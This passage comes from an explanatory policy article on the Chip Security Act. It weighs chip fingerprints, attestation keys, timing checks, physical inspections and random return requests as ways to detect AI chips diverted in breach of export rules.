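The first requirement covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. A method tested on 24 H200s would have difficulty meeting that standard, so fingerprints would more plausibly be introduced later, as an improvement. If the act became law in December 2026, exported chips would need a first safeguard by December 2027, but might not need an improved one until December 2030. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the delay. The May 2025 version allowed 180 days for the first safeguard and one year for the assessment.

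The assessment would fill some gaps in the research on fingerprints. Commerce would have to examine how easily someone could tamper with each method and estimate the cost of circumventing it on a large scale. No published study estimates that cost for an AI chip's fingerprint.

### What would follow a failed check

The committee's March version required the final rule to make companies tell Commerce whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, whereas under Huizenga's June amendment the rule "may" include that requirement. This is probably the most important difference between the two versions for masking.

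Under the March wording, the exporter would have to report a chip whose fingerprint did not match, even if nobody knew why, because the check would have failed to confirm the chip's location. An operator therefore could not avoid the report by making the result ambiguous. If Commerce left out the reporting requirement, the exporter might treat the same mismatch as a technical fault and not report it. Both versions allow companies a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first.

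The penalties would come from existing export law. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, so a failed check would lead to questions and perhaps an investigation while the chip kept running. This makes a false alarm less harmful to an honest operator, but it also gives a dishonest operator more time to use the chip.

Following up the reports would take staff. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Their work would include writing regulations, processing licence applications and finding unlicensed exporters. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed a check, each of the ten would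 also have 100 failures to deal with. Avellar and Grunewald say that BIS already struggles to carry out its checks, and that even the $450 million the administration has requested for the agency for 2027 would not close the gap. They therefore favour methods that private companies and accredited auditors can carry out alongside BIS.

### The dispute over feasibility

The lawmakers who introduced the bill said the necessary technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

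Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia's own staff told him otherwise. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview in which Foster described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

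Both sides have a stake in the bill, since Foster wants it to pass and the association's members would have to pay for the tracking. But the H100 prototype and Nvidia's work on its own location software support Foster on the narrow question of whether a chip can respond to a timing check. The association's word "infeasible" is also hard to apply to the whole bill, because Commerce could choose inspections, which already exist.

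The complaint that the system is untested is fairer. A demonstration in which a chip responds shows that the software works, but not how many legitimate chips would fail the check across thousands of data centres, or how well the system would work when operators want it to fail. Foster's account of Nvidia's reaction doesn't settle those questions either, because the company might be able to install a mechanism without being able to guarantee that nobody will evade it.

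In September 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) took a position between the two. Their report, *Tracking AI Chips*, concludes that the United States could deploy location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The checks would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but they have "significant shortcomings" that limit their value and that the researchers think have received too little attention.

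A fingerprint would need to be more reliable if a company lost its export licence for every failed check than if investigators only used failed checks to decide where to look first.

### Replica servers at an inspection

Physical inspections can fail too. In March 2026, a week before the committee vote, prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. All three were affiliated with Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and one was a co-founder.

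According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replicas to deceive inspectors after the real servers had gone to China. The replicas had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed during the inspection as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. These are accusations, but they describe a weakness that any inspection based on labels would have, because inspectors can't tell from a sticker whether the matching chip, or any chip, is inside the box.

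Avellar and Grunewald propose mostly simple remedies. They suggest that inspectors check the company's representatives against names it submitted in advance, look for signs of tampering on the labels, and test whether the equipment works. They also suggest using serial numbers as a quick first screen, then confirming a chip's identity by switching it on and having it sign a message with its key.

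Asking the servers to perform any task would have exposed replicas like the ones in the indictment without a fingerprint, because a server that doesn't work can't sign a message or run a fingerprinting program. Fingerprints become useful when the substitute is a working server.

### Labels, keys and fingerprints

A manufacturer can identify a chip more permanently by writing a number into the die, for example by blowing microscopic fuses that nobody can restore. The number can't peel off, and it doesn't change with heat or wear. But it isn't secret, because the chip outputs it on request, so receiving the right number over a network does not prove that the right chip sent it. An inspector gets better evidence by reading the number directly from the chip than by receiving it through the operator's software.

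An attestation key provides stronger proof because the chip can sign a new challenge without revealing the key. The verifier also needs no threshold, since a signature is either valid or invalid.

The table shows what an inspector could expect from each method if it worked as intended.

| Device in the rack | Serial label | Number in the die | Attestation key | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
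| Non-working replica with a copied label | Matches | No response | No response | No response |
| Working chip of the same model with a copied label | Matches | Differs | Fails | Should not match |
| The right chip, after heat or wear | Matches | Matches | Passes | May not match |

A label is the weakest of these. The number and the key both identify a working substitute, and neither drifts as fingerprints do. This leaves fingerprints with a fairly narrow use, protecting against the loss of a key. If someone extracted a key and used it on another device, that device should still produce a different fingerprint, unless its operator could simulate the right one in time.

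Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a fingerprint, but using both would tell an inspector more. An operator would have to defeat both to fake a valid signature with a matching fingerprint. If the signature is valid but the fingerprint doesn't match, the cause could be a stolen key, a masked chip or ordinary drift, and the inspector would know which chip to examine.

A fingerprint could not tell investigators where the missing servers had gone or who had moved them. It would identify a chip, while a shipping record usually describes a server, so someone would have to record which chips each server contained. It would also be useless for a chip that the manufacturer had never enrolled. Like timing checks and signatures, it would work only on a chip that is switched on. Avellar and Grunewald point out that nobody can check a chip remotely while it is in transit or in a warehouse, so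 a diversion at that stage would go unnoticed until the chip failed to appear.

### Checks in layers

Avellar and Grunewald suspect that any single method can be evaded and recommend combining several. Timing checks would run continuously as the first line of detection. Auditors would occasionally confirm the results by video, and would visit in person when an export was high-risk or something looked wrong. They estimate that developing the chip's firmware for the timing checks would cost under $1 million, on top of the yearly cost of the landmark servers.

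They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but intrusive and expensive. Video inspections get a medium rating, partly because AI can now generate a convincing live view of a data centre that isn't there. An auditor can make this harder by asking staff to do something unscripted, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack. Paper records get a low rating because people can forge them and hide behind complicated corporate structures.

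The records still matter, because an inspector needs to know which chips should be present. This is hard to know when chips pass from Nvidia to a server builder, then to a distributor, a reseller and finally a customer. CSET recommends making one party responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times. That party would be a natural choice to keep the enrolled fingerprints too. CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Huizenga's amendment allows Commerce to keep a record of each chip's location and user but does not require it, which Rehman considers a mistake.

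Rehman also objects that the act calls for "periodic" inspections, which a company might predict. Rehman argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice, so that nobody has time to prepare the site.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that, instead of visiting, BIS pick chips at random from a register and order their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that had secretly been moved abroad would be hard to bring back in time. If a chip failed to arrive, arrived late or showed signs of tampering, BIS would investigate or inspect the site.

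This works well against large diversions. If a fraction $f$ of an operator's chips is missing and BIS asks for $n$ chips at random, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is about

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If a tenth of the chips are missing, 22 requests have a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip. If one in a hundred is missing, that chance falls to 20%, and reaching 90% takes about 230 requests.

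Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden on operators to be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips replaces about 45 a year. Twenty-two requests would add about half that number, but 230 would add about five times as many. The burden therefore grows from small to considerable as BIS tries to catch smaller diversions.

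The two assessments disagree about how good this method is. Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests and timing checks equally high for effectiveness. CSET compared methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and judged timing checks more robust than mail-in inspections. It recommends using timing checks to find leads and physical inspections to follow them up. It would also let companies choose their own methods during a trial period, before BIS decides whether to mandate any of them.

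Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator told to return a chip could send a replica, or a different chip carrying the right chip's serial number, and that embassy staff would need training to notice. A fingerprint could help, and the operator would not control the measurement as in a remote check, because BIS would have the chip in its own machine, with its own software and cooling. If a chip had failed a remote check because of something in the operator's machine, it might match again in BIS's. BIS would first have to establish that removal and shipping do not change an unaltered chip's fingerprint.
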